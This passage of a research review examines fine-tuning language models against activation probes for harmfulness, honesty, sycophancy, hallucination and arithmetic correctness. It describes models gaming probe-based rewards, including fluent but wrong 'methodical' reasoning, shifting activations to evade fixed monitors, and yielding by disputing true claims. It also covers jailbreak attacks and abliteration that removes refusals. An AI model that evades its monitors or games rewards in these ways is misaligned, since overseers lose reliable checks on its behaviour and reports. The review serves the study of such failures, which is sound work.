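3. Backpropagation runs through the probe into the model and changes the LoRA weights to lower the scores. The update also includes a KL penalty, computed on 16 ordinary exchanges.
4. The researchers leave the probe as it is, or they run the labeled answers through the changed model and refit the probe to the new activations.

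They trained for 50 steps on harmfulness and 30 on honesty. The loss is

loss = H + β·KL

where H is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 + z), taken over the tokens of the answers. The constant β was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models. The hinge loss is zero for any score z of −1 or lower and rises by 1 for every point above that, so it pushes equally hard on a token that scores 5 and one that scores 0. Wehner and Fritz's penalty, the toxicity probability p, has a slope of p(1 − p). That is 0.25 at a score of 0 but only 0.007 at a score of 5, so their penalty hardly affects the tokens that the probe is most certain about.

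Libon and colleagues also tried a cross-entropy loss, which keeps pushing a token even when it is already well on the harmless side, though with decreasing strength. The two losses gave almost the same trade-off between safety and general ability.

### Sixteen probes instead of one

Harmful answers differ a lot, and a single linear boundary has to cover instructions for fraud as well as threats. The second detector therefore uses 16 probes. When the researchers fit it, a harmless token has to score −1 or lower on all 16, while a harmful token only has to score at least 1 on the one probe assigned to it. Writing vₖ for the score of probe k, the loss is

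- harmless token: the sum of max(0, 1 + vₖ) over all 16 probes
- harmful token: max(0, 1 − vₖ) for its assigned probe only

plus penalties that favor small weights. The harmless region is what remains after 16 flat cuts, a shape that mathematicians call a polytope. In the nonlinear variant, a small network first re-encodes the activation and the 16 probes read the result. Refitting changes the probes but leaves this network alone.

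The number of probes in the nonlinear detector made little difference on Mistral, where Libon and colleagues tried between 1 and 64 and got largely overlapping trade-offs. In their main runs, however, the 16-probe detector reached lower harmfulness than a single linear probe, even though both had separated harmful from harmless text about equally well on the original models. A detector's classification accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to how well it worked as a training signal.

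### Why a fixed probe fails

For a linear probe, the hinge loss pushes the activation of every token that scores above −1 in the same direction, opposite to the probe's weight vector w, whatever the token means. As with Wehner and Fritz's penalty, the generator can reduce the loss most easily by shifting all activations by the same amount.

Suppose harmful answers score 2 on average, harmless ones score −2, and w has length 2. Moving every activation 1.5 units in the direction opposite to w lowers every score by 3, so the averages become −1 and −5. The average harmful token now has a loss of zero, but the two kinds of answer are as far apart as before, and the model may write the same text. If the researchers then refit the probe, raising its constant by 3 is enough to bring the averages back to 2 and −2, which undoes the reduction in loss. The loss stays low after refitting only if the new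 probe also scores the answers' activations like those of harmless text, and the most direct way to produce such activations is to write harmless text.

Libon and colleagues saw this shift in their fixed-probe runs. The average scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together until the harmful average crossed the boundary at zero. On Llama, the whole set of activations moved across the boundary within the first few steps, with the two classes still separate.

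The researchers measured the effect on behavior with StrongREJECT, a test in which a language model rates from 0 to 1 how much real help an answer gives with a harmful request. The scores below are for 40 requests from ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful prompts. General ability is the average accuracy on MMLU (knowledge questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions). For each run, the researchers considered only the training steps that kept at least 95% of the original general ability, and chose the one with the lowest StrongREJECT score on a different set of prompts.

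| Training | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: ability | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Fixed, one probe | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Fixed, 16 probes | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Updated, one probe | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Updated, 16 probes | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Refitted from scratch, one probe | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
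| Refitted from scratch, 16 probes | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

Fine-tuning against fixed probes removed between 8% and 30% of the harmfulness, while fine-tuning against updated probes removed between 70% and 99%. Using 16 fixed probes worked no better than using one, since a common shift in the activations can lower all 16 scores at once.

The difference between fixed and updated probes is far too large to be noise, but the smaller differences in the table may be noise. In a later test on the same 40 requests, the Llama model trained with one updated probe started from a score of 0.35 instead of 0.22. The table therefore doesn't show whether continuing from the previous probe's weights is better than fitting a new probe each time. On Llama, fitting new probes worked better with one probe and worse with 16.

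The updated probes also rotated during training, by up to about 90 degrees from their original direction. Libon and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes were tracking a moving harmfulness direction. Some of the rotation may have occurred simply because many directions can separate the same two classes. Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes were about 76 degrees apart on average, even though all were fitted to the same unchanged model.

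### Honesty under pressure

For honesty, the labeled examples were answers a model had written either honestly or under an instruction to deceive. The detectors read 16 middle and later layers of Qwen3-14B. Libon and colleagues measured the result on 100 items from MASK, a benchmark in which a model is first asked plainly what it believes and then pressured to say something else. An answer is honest if it does not contradict the stated belief.

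The 16-probe nonlinear detector raised the share of honest answers from 47% to 70%. One updated linear probe per layer raised it to 63%, and 16 per layer raised it to 75%. General ability stayed close to the original level. The researchers picked the training step that scored highest on the same 100 items used for these figures, so the figures are probably somewhat too high, but a rise of 23 or 28 points is too large to come from that choice alone.

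Training changed the content of the model's answers, which a constant shift in activations could hardly have done. When told to write a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented a whistleblower and a declassified memo. The model trained against 16 probes replied that the animal was real and that no credible evidence suggested otherwise. It also falsely claimed that a museum had first labeled the skeleton a *Diplodocus*, but MASK doesn't penalize such errors because it checks only the belief in question. When told to act as a public relations assistant and answer only yes or no, the original model denied something it had affirmed when asked plainly, while the trained model answered truthfully.

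### Comparison with DPO, steering and attacks

On Mistral, Libon and colleagues also compared probe training with DPO and two steering methods, using the same pairs of harmful and harmless BeaverTails answers for each. One steering method adds a difference-of-means vector at layer 19. The other, SafeFlow, uses the 16-probe detector during generation and moves any activation outside the harmless region back toward it in 100 small gradient steps. Fine-tuning gave a better trade-off than steering at every amount of data they tried, from 500 to 5,000 pairs. Probe training did better than DPO with few pairs and about as well with 5,000.

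This comparison does not isolate the value of a probe's signal, because DPO trained only on the fixed BeaverTails pairs, while probe training also had the model answer new harmful prompts at every step. A method that scored those new answers with a text classifier would have been a closer comparison.

The researchers then attacked the finished models in two standard ways. One appends a string of tokens that an optimizer chose to make the model comply, and the other begins the model's answer with compliant text. The scores are again StrongREJECT averages.

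| Model | Training | No attack | Optimized string | Compliant opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Mistral | DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Mistral | Updated, one probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Mistral | Updated, 16 probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama | None (abliterated) | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Llama | Original safety training | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
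| Llama | DPO, 750 pairs | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Llama | DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Llama | Updated, one probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Llama | Updated, 16 probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The compliant opening is the more informative test. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to begin with a refusal, so it loses much of its effect once the answer has begun with agreement. The probes score every token, and probe training kept harmfulness low even after such an opening. The optimized string is a weak test here because it made the untrained models less harmful than a direct request did. It probably disrupts a model that would otherwise have complied, so DPO's good results against it on Llama are not strong evidence of resistance. Libon and colleagues acknowledge that neither attack was adapted to probe training, and other researchers have defeated activation-based defenses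 with adapted attacks.

### When a request about a bomb gets a recipe

A StrongREJECT score near zero means that an answer gives no real help with a harmful request, whether or not the model refused. Libon and colleagues had a language model categorize the answers to 100 harmful prompts, and explicit refusals made up at most 1% at the selected steps of the updated runs. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, a fine-tuned model explained that in cooking a "bomb" is an exceptionally flavorful dish and gave a recipe for creamy garlic shrimp pasta. The answer to a request for help with tax evasion contained tips on paying less tax legally.

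Other answers only looked compliant, with a suitable title and nothing usable below it. A large share was broken text, especially from Mistral. When asked for a strategy for posting fake customer reviews, the trained Llama model announced the strategy and then counted from 1 to past 60.

The training method may explain this result. The loss only pushes the activations at layer 19 toward those of harmless answers, token by token, as the model writes. It includes no example of a good answer to a harmful request. The later layers choose the next word from these activations, so activations typical of harmless instructions would usually lead to something like a recipe. If training pushes the activations to values that no natural text produces, the later layers may produce broken text instead. The starting models also matter. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, which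 describes very similar experiments, notes that abliteration had removed its models' refusal mechanism or that they never had one. A model that already refuses some requests might have responded to the same training by refusing more of them.

The recipe is a success in the sense that the unwanted content is gone, so this is neither semantic evasion nor representation evasion. It is less clear whether the model recognizes the request as dangerous and changes the subject, or has learned to misread it. Libon and colleagues fitted a new probe to the trained Llama model and scored one of the recipe answers token by token. The answer looked harmless on average, but the probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". They conclude that the harmful concept is still detectable. But the word may well appear in many of the harmful BeaverTails answers, so a probe could react to it even if the model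 hasn't understood the request. A more direct test would be to fit a probe on the prompt's tokens, which the training never scored, or to ask the trained model whether the request is dangerous.

The difference matters for people with legitimate questions, because a model that misreads dangerous-sounding words could also give a recipe to a student of military history. The researchers tested for overcaution with 250 safe prompts from XSTest, many of which sound dangerous, and at most 6% of the answers were full or partial refusals. But the test counts refusals, so an answer to the wrong question could pass as compliance.

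Four of the Llama models lost their safety when Libon and colleagues fine-tuned them further on 400 harmless conversations. The harmfulness of the model trained against 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had ordinary safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. Training against probes had evidently removed neither the knowledge needed for harmful answers nor the tendency to give them. The researchers suggest that further training overrides the small LoRA update that made the model safe, but they did not test this.

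Abliteration raised the harmfulness score of the original Llama model from 0.09 to 0.76. A second abliteration, applied to the models trained with continuously updated probes, changed their scores by only −0.03 to +0.07. Abliteration removes the directions that produce refusals, and these models hardly ever refuse, so their resistance to it may be a side effect of the odd way they avoid harmful answers.

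### What a new probe can still read

After training, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the models and tested them on held-out text. The figures are the AUROC at the best layer.

| Model and property | Before training | After one fixed probe | After one updated probe | After 16 updated probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
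| Qwen, dishonesty | 0.99 | – | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A developer who refits the monitor after training can therefore still detect both properties. However, Fel and colleagues later found in the same setting that the AUROC of the monitor from before training fell sharply, even when the training probe was refitted. This drop did not occur when the rewards came from a frozen reader.

The AUROC of a refitted probe is also a poor indicator of behavior. It was practically the same whether the models were trained with a fixed probe, which left them largely harmful, or with an updated one, which did not. A model can represent text as harmful and still write it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same gap between representation and behavior in models that had received ordinary safety training, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma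 3.

The dishonesty probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 on answers from the dataset the researchers fitted it on, where the dishonest answers came from explicit instructions to deceive. On MASK, the same kind of probe reached only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterward. Training against the probes still made Qwen more honest on MASK, but a monitor built on them would miss many of the remaining lies.

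Some critics of such training worry that constant refitting will eventually make a property hard for any probe to read. Libon and colleagues saw little of this over 50 steps, except in some later layers when they fitted a new probe from scratch each time. The runs were short, used models with only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all used the same method, an attached hinge loss with LoRA. Libon and colleagues leave open what stronger optimization would do. They also chose properties with large labeled datasets and good independent judges, whereas a developer might most want to use probes for properties that have neither.

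The researchers always refitted the harmfulness probe to the same BeaverTails answers, which other models had written, while the training loss scored the current model's own answers. In principle, a model could learn to represent its own harmful answers differently from those in BeaverTails, and the refitted probe would miss them while still classifying the BeaverTails answers correctly. Libon and colleagues partially checked for this by testing the refitted probes on answers to the kind of prompts used in training. On Mistral, the AUROC went from 0.97 to 0.96 after training with one probe and to 0.91 with 16. The check was only partial because the original model, rather than the trained one, had written those answers. The low StrongREJECT scores rule out large-scale evasion of this kind here, because the judge scored the text itself. For a property that no judge can check, the researchers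 would have to keep labeling the current model's own answers during training.

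## Rewarding fewer hallucinations with probes on a frozen copy

Libon and colleagues kept their probes accurate by refitting them after every update. A developer can avoid refitting by running the probe on a model that training doesn't change. Papadatos and Freedman did this in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), where they ran a probe on a reward model that scores a chat model's answers. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Reward models can encourage it because they learn from human ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them.

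They fitted a linear probe to the reward model's activations on about 400 labeled answers and subtracted its score S from the ordinary reward R:

new reward = R − λS

The researchers set λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much between answers as the reward did. The open model OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the researchers kept the comment with the highest reward. GPT-4 judged how much more positive the comments were when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. As the number of comments to choose from increased, this gap grew with the original reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but shrank when the penalty was added.

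The probe may partly have detected tone, because the non-sycophantic comment in its training examples about poems was always neutral. But a preference for neutral comments would also make the selected comments depend less on the user's opinion. Papadatos and Freedman only selected among finished comments and never trained OpenChat, so their experiment put little optimization pressure on the probe.

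### Finding false claims and grading corrections

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire used probe scores as rewards to train Gemma-3-12B to hallucinate less, meaning to present fewer falsehoods as fact. They gave the model about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history, and asked for as many specific details as possible. Its answers contained about 65 checkable claims each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, checked about 5 million of these claims twice and found 23% of them unsupported.

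The researchers used Gemini's labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations. The probes work together with the model as follows:

1. A localization probe finds the claims by predicting, for each token, whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before it.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that each claim is false and flags the claim if this is at least 0.7.
3. The model sees the flagged claim in a separate context, decides whether to stand by it, correct it or retract it, and writes a short note.
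4. A correction probe or a retraction probe estimates the probability that the note has properly dealt with the error.

In one example, the model wrote that Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times, then corrected the number to seven in a note. With a retraction, the reader would have learned only that the claim was unreliable.

These probes are more complex than the linear ones in the earlier experiments. All four use attention, which lets them weight tokens differently, and the localization probe is a small four-layer transformer. On claims that Gemini had marked out, the classification probe reached an AUROC of 0.94.

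### Rewards from a frozen copy

During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The model being trained writes the notes, the copy processes their text, and the probe scores serve as rewards, but no gradient passes through the probes. Goodfire argues that many ways of using a model's internals in training fail because they work against gradient descent. Because the copy is frozen, the model can raise its reward only by writing different notes.

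But some bad notes might still get a high score from the probes. The original Gemma therefore also judges the text of each note, and the reward follows these rules:

| Note | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
| Empty of substance, or mentions the grading setup | 0 |
| Stands by the claim, or does not do what the model chose to do | 0 |
| Correction | correction probe's probability, kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |
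| Correction less specific than the original claim | the same, but at most 0.65 |
| Retraction | 0.65 × (retraction probe's probability − λ), with the part in brackets kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |

Retractions earn less because admitting ignorance is easier than supplying the right fact. The value of λ rises when retractions make up more than 40% of the notes and falls when they make up less. Without this correction, the model might have learned to retract almost everything. After 60 updates, it correctly retracted about half of the flagged false claims and fixed fewer than 3%. By the end of training, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

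The reward also includes a KL penalty. Prasad and colleagues reset the penalty's reference model to the current model every 192 updates, so the penalty limits how quickly the model changes more than how much it can change in total.

Prasad and colleagues trained for 360 updates, each on 32,768 notes, and put the cost at roughly $2,500 in a blog post. The paper gives $3,818 for computing the rewards in the first 300 updates alone, so $2,500 can't be the full cost if both figures were calculated the same way. Both are small compared with the $344,064 they estimate for web searches if Gemini had graded the same notes. But Gemini also had to label the probes' training data, which would have cost around $58,000 at the same price per search, assuming one search per request. A developer pays for this labeling only once and can reuse the probes.

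Selecting notes with the probes also worked better than selecting them with Gemma's own written scores. When the untrained model wrote one note for each flagged false claim, it fixed or correctly retracted 17% of the claims. Choosing from 256 notes per claim raised this to 34% with the probes, but only to 22% with Gemma's written scores. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written scores made the model hallucinate more.

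### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the trained model on 999 new questions, with Gemini again checking the facts. Their main result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, comes from running the trained model with the probes. When a probe flags a claim, the system inserts a note into the answer and the model continues writing from there. The table divides the reduction into three parts, each given as a percentage of the untrained model's false claims.

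| Setup | Fewer errors by the model itself | Fewer errors after inserted notes | Errors fixed or retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, notes inserted | 0 | 25.9 | 5.0 | 30.9 |
| Trained, notes kept separate | 10.0 | 0 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| Trained, notes inserted | 10.0 | 34.7 | 11.8 | 56.6 |
| Trained, best of 32 notes inserted | 10.0 | 35.4 | 12.5 | 58.0 |

The untrained model made about 17.5 false claims per answer, and training alone lowered this to 15.8. With notes inserted, the model made 9.6. The notes then fixed or retracted 3.1 of those but wrongly disputed 0.9 true claims. Counting these disputes as new errors leaves about 7.4. Most of the 3.1 were retractions, so the reader still sees the false claim, followed by a warning not to trust it.

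The largest part of the reduction comes from how notes affect the rest of the answer. The model is less likely to build on an early mistake if a note has corrected it, and having its own corrections in context may also make it write more carefully. Answers with notes contained about 59 claims instead of 63, but at the usual error rate this drop would account for only about a sixth of the effect.

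The untrained model with the same monitoring already achieved 30.9%, so more than half of the 58% requires no training. With one note per claim in both cases, training added about 26 points over that baseline: 10 from the model itself, 9 from the effect of notes on later text and 7 from better notes.

The 10 points from the model itself are probably the most interesting part, because the reward applied only to the notes, not to the answers that contained the errors. Learning to correct false claims evidently also made the model produce somewhat fewer of them. But a developer who deployed the trained model without the probes would get only this 10% reduction.

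Goodfire has a commercial interest in the larger number. It sells Silico, a platform for training and debugging models, for $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. Goodfire's research page, *Large Language Models*, attributes the 58% to training and compares it to the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, without separating out the effect of monitoring. In an earlier Cognitive Revolution interview, *Don't Fight Backprop*, though, founders Balsam and Tom McGrath, the chief scientist, acknowledge that such techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet. Goodfire has also published a viewer with answers from before and after training, so outsiders can inspect some of the notes.

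### Was behavior easier to change than representations?

In their blog post, Prasad and colleagues write that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". Their experiment could not show this, because training never rewarded a change in representations. With a frozen reader, the second term of the gradient is zero, so one would expect no representation evasion even if it were very easy. Comparing the two would require repeating the training with the probes reading the current model, then testing whether the probes still worked.

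Activations can drift even when training doesn't reward drift, so the researchers tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model. For each flagged claim, they generated 32 notes, found the most common action, and selected the highest-scoring note with that action. The selected notes fixed or correctly retracted 55.5% of the flagged false claims when the reward probes read the frozen copy, and 55.3% when the probes read the trained model.

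This is encouraging, but the test may not be very sensitive. A single note without any selection already succeeded 52.2% of the time, so the probes had little room to make a difference. Picking a random note with the winning action would have been a better baseline. The test also depends only on how the probes rank the notes, so it would miss a shift that changed all scores equally.

The classification probe provides better evidence against such a shift because its cutoff stayed at 0.7. It flagged about 62% of the untrained model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's when applied to each model's own activations. Of the claims it flagged in the trained model's answers, 88% were false, about the same as before training. These numbers would probably have changed much more if training had moved all activations in one direction, as happened with Libon and colleagues' fixed probes.

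The transfer tests add evidence that 360 updates caused little accidental drift at the layers the probes use. This also means a developer can run the monitor on the trained model without keeping the frozen copy in memory. However, the model may not have changed much. On checkable claims, the KL divergence between the trained and frozen models' next-token probabilities averaged less than 0.02 per token. The tests don't show how well the probes would work after much longer training, or if training rewarded the model for evading them.

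The claim about behavior makes more sense when applied to semantic evasion. With a frozen reader, the model can still learn to write notes that mislead the probes, and in Cundy and Gleave's experiments this kind of freedom led to undetected lies. Prasad and colleagues' model instead learned to write notes that Gemini also rated much better, though they say further optimization could plausibly change this.

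### Checks for semantic evasion

Gemini judged the finished text using web searches, but it had also labeled the probes' training data with the same prompts, so the probes may share its mistakes about which corrections are true. To guard against this, the researchers spot-checked more than 500 labels with their own web searches. They do not report how often they disagreed with Gemini's labels.

They also checked whether training had side effects on the answers. A model could avoid false claims by making fewer claims overall, but the trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer without inserted notes, compared with 63.6 before training. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better in 508. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, while MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. These checks make it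 unlikely that training damaged the model's ordinary answers. They provide less evidence about the notes, which the reward probes scored.

The paper includes 20 randomly chosen notes, seven of which Gemini rated as successful corrections. Most of the seven contain a denial of the original claim followed by a more general replacement. For example, the model had cited a 2010 study by Weinberg and colleagues on cancer metabolism. In the note, it wrote that there was no such study and that the link was instead "generally understood through numerous studies". This is better than an invented citation, but the same kind of correction works for many topics and requires little knowledge. The cap on vague corrections discourages this approach but doesn't eliminate it.

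The same formula can fail when the claim is partly right. In one retraction, the model questioned whether an algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic exists, when the mistakes were in the author list and conference name. In another, it denied the existence of a well-known Supreme Court case because it had invented some of the facts around it.

The clearest problem is that the model almost stopped standing by true claims that the classification probe flagged by mistake. The share it stood by fell from 29% to 44%, depending on the run, before training to at most 0.3% afterward. Standing by a claim always earned a reward of zero, even if the claim was true, and the reward probes had learned only from notes about false claims, so the model learned to give in whenever it was challenged. In one of the random examples, it had apparently invented a sculptor to illustrate a point of contract law, then interrupted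 itself to object that no such sculptor was known.

This comes close to semantic evasion, since a note that disputes a true claim can score well on a probe that was not trained on such cases. The 58% figure already includes this damage, and without it the reduction would have been about five points larger. Rewarding the generator for standing by true claims might fix much of the problem, but the probes would need training examples of that kind.

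In about 3% of cases, notes also derailed the rest of the answer. In an answer about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected a detail and later wrote that it had never heard of the case. It then kept making statements about the case and immediately retracting them. Prasad and colleagues had trained the model to write notes in a separate context, but had not trained it to continue answers that contained them. They expect that training a more capable model on such answers would solve the problem.

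## One probe of arithmetic correctness as selector, steering direction and reward

Prasad and colleagues had to rely on Gemini to judge which claims were true. With arithmetic puzzles, a short program can check every answer exactly. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course report, used such puzzles to test one probe in several roles.

In the puzzle, called Countdown, the model has to combine three or four numbers into an equation that equals a target, using each number exactly once. Given 97, 11 and 46 and a target of 62, one solution is 97 − 46 + 11. The model is Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. It writes out its reasoning and then gives an equation. The checking program awards 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 if it finds no equation.

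Yeung and Ramaswamy started from a model that had learned the task by supervised training on written solutions. They then trained it for 100 steps of reinforcement learning with the program's score as the reward, which raised its accuracy on new puzzles from 29% to 55%.

### What the probe reads

The probe is a logistic regression on the layer-16 activation at the marker that ends the reasoning, and it predicts whether the equation that follows will be correct. On 406 new puzzles, its AUROC was 0.98 for the model trained with the exact check, while a probe fitted to the supervised model reached 0.90. At random positions within the reasoning, the AUROC was only 0.56.

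The model has often tested its equation by the time it stops reasoning, which helps explain the high figure. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the same puzzle. It computed the result of each attempt and then wrote a verdict, such as "this works" or "not 28". Just before the verdict, linear probes could usually tell with over 90% accuracy whether the attempt had succeeded. Correctness is harder to predict on mathematics problems in general. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, reached about 80% accuracy with a linear classifier on Llama 3.1 8B. Training may also matter, since *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes predict correctness much better in a reasoning model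 than in its non-reasoning counterpart.

### Choosing among answers

For each puzzle, Yeung and Ramaswamy generated 16 answers and kept the one that the probe scored highest. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. Stopping once an answer scored at least 0.95 gave 67.5% accuracy with an average of 6.3 answers per puzzle. They also used the probe's scores to choose which answers to withhold. When they withheld about half, 98% of the rest were correct.

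The probe's AUROC of 0.98 comes partly from telling easy puzzles from hard ones, which doesn't help to choose among answers to the same puzzle. When calculated separately for each puzzle, its AUROC averaged 0.93.

Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated these measurements on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.974, choosing among 16 answers added 8.6 points, and accuracy was at least 93% when the probe withheld about half of the answers. They did not use this model to repeat the steering tests or the training with probe scores.

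Guo and colleagues provide independent evidence from larger models. They fitted a small scorer, with about 270,000 parameters, to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Using the scorer to choose among 64 answers to each competition mathematics problem raised accuracy from 47.2% to 62.6%. The best of seven reward models that read only the text, each with about 7 billion parameters or more, reached 53.4%.

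### Steering toward correctness

To test steering, Yeung and Ramaswamy added the probe's direction to the activation at the end of the reasoning and let the model continue. They scaled the added vector to 0.5, 1 or 2 times the length of the average activation. On 97 puzzles, accuracy was 7.2 points lower, 2.1 points higher and 3.1 points lower, respectively, than with a random direction of the same length. Treating the two conditions as independent samples gives a standard error of about 7 points for each difference, so the test found no effect but could have missed a modest one.

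It isn't clear how steering toward "correct" could help. A model can make a text more positive by choosing different words, but whether an equation is correct depends on the puzzle. By the end of the reasoning, the model has often settled on an equation, and the steering signal has no information about which equation would solve the puzzle.

Lee and colleagues print a few examples in which steering changed the model's verdict on its answer instead. Their model had to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38. Without steering, it computed 87 − 38 + 3 = 52 and noted that this was not 46. With the probe's direction added at layers 24 to 36, it computed 52 again, declared success and submitted the equation. A probe's direction can therefore affect what a model writes without affecting its accuracy, and Yeung and Ramaswamy measured only accuracy. These are only a few examples from a different model, but counting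 how often Yeung and Ramaswamy's steered model claimed success would have been a more informative test.

### Rewarding the probe's score

Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's probability of correctness as the only reward. They trained twice, starting once from the model trained with the exact check and once from the supervised model. The table shows averages during training.

| Step | Exact-check start: probe | Exact-check start: program | Supervised start: probe | Supervised start: program |
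|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Both runs ended with a nearly perfect probe score and much worse answers. In the first run, the damage took about 30 steps to appear, but stopping before then would have gained almost nothing, because the program's score never rose by more than about a point.

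The headline loss of 25 points comes from the first run's training log, while the loss of 22 points was measured on new puzzles in the second run. On new puzzles, the first run lost 31 points, falling from 55.0% to 23.6%. The log probably understates the loss because it seems to include the 0.1 awarded for readable wrong equations. In the second run, for example, 7.3% of the final answers to new puzzles were correct. If all the others earned 0.1, the average would be 0.166, which is the final value in the log.

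Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the failure to giving the model "gradient access" to the probe. This is misleading, because the score is detached, with no gradient passing through the probe. Their algorithm, RLOO, samples several answers to each puzzle and computes an advantage for each:

A = r − (average reward of the other answers)

The update then follows A∇log π, where A is the answer's advantage (its reward minus the average reward of the others) and π is its probability. An answer that scores 0.9 when the others average 0.5 has an advantage of 0.4 and becomes more likely, whatever the reason for its score. Detaching the score did not prevent the failure. The KL penalty could hardly have prevented it either, because with a weight of 0.001, the second run's final divergence of 0.54 would have reduced the reward by about 0.0005.

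### What the model learned to write

In the second run, the model learned to sound methodical. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted how many of seven features each answer's reasoning contained, such as "let me", "step by step", numbered steps or words like "verified". Answers averaged 2.0 features with the exact check as the reward and 4.3 with the probe. The share of answers with at least three was 15% with the exact check and 100% with the probe. The correlation between the number of features and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03.

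For the puzzle with 97, 11 and 46, this model wrote that it would analyze the problem step by step and then answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97). The expression uses 97 twice and equals 137 instead of 62.

This looks mainly like semantic evasion. The wording changed in a way that had correlated with correctness in the probe's training data, and the reward never directly favored a shift in activations. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports a similar failure with a separate model that rates each step of a solution. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with those ratings as its reward reached 31% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 71% when the reward was for correct final answers. It again wrote orderly steps with wrong mathematics. Representation evasion was impossible there because the rating model read only the text and did not change. The same reward did almost no harm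 to a 7-billion-parameter model.

Representation drift may still have contributed to the high probe scores. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the reader as a frozen reference model, but they reloaded it from the latest checkpoint in each round, so its activations changed during training. They do not report how the original model would score the final answers, and they did not fit a new probe to the final model. Both checks would have been cheap, since the whole project cost about $265 in computing.

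The methodical style is probably not the full explanation either. A feature with a correlation of 0.32 could not by itself give an AUROC of 0.98, so on ordinary answers the probe must mostly have used something else. It may have detected the model's own judgment of whether an answer was correct, and training may have taught the model to judge wrong equations to be correct. Removing the stock phrases and scoring the answers again could test the role of style. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest fitting future probes to correct and incorrect solutions rewritten in the same neutral style, but have not tried it.

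They report no counts of these features for the first run, so there is less evidence about it. They say that its model learned to give many answers in a row, that the second run's model learned to give just one, and that both behaviors exploited the probe. But the probe's score comes from the end of the reasoning, before the first answer, so extra answers could not have raised it. In their appendix, they also say that the training software stopped each reply after one answer, and they attribute the repeated answers to a technical mismatch in the evaluation.

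### Steering again after training

Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated the steering test on the final model from the first run. They conclude that training gave the probe's direction some causal effect. The table shows accuracy before and after this training, along with the length of the added vector relative to the average activation.

| Length | Before: probe direction | Before: random direction | After: probe direction | After: random direction |
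|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7% | 57.7% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

The claim rests on the 8.3-point gap at length 1. Most of that gap comes from the random direction, which lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, while the probe's direction raised it by only 1.6. If the second test also used about 97 puzzles, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors. At length 2, accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the random direction than with the probe's.

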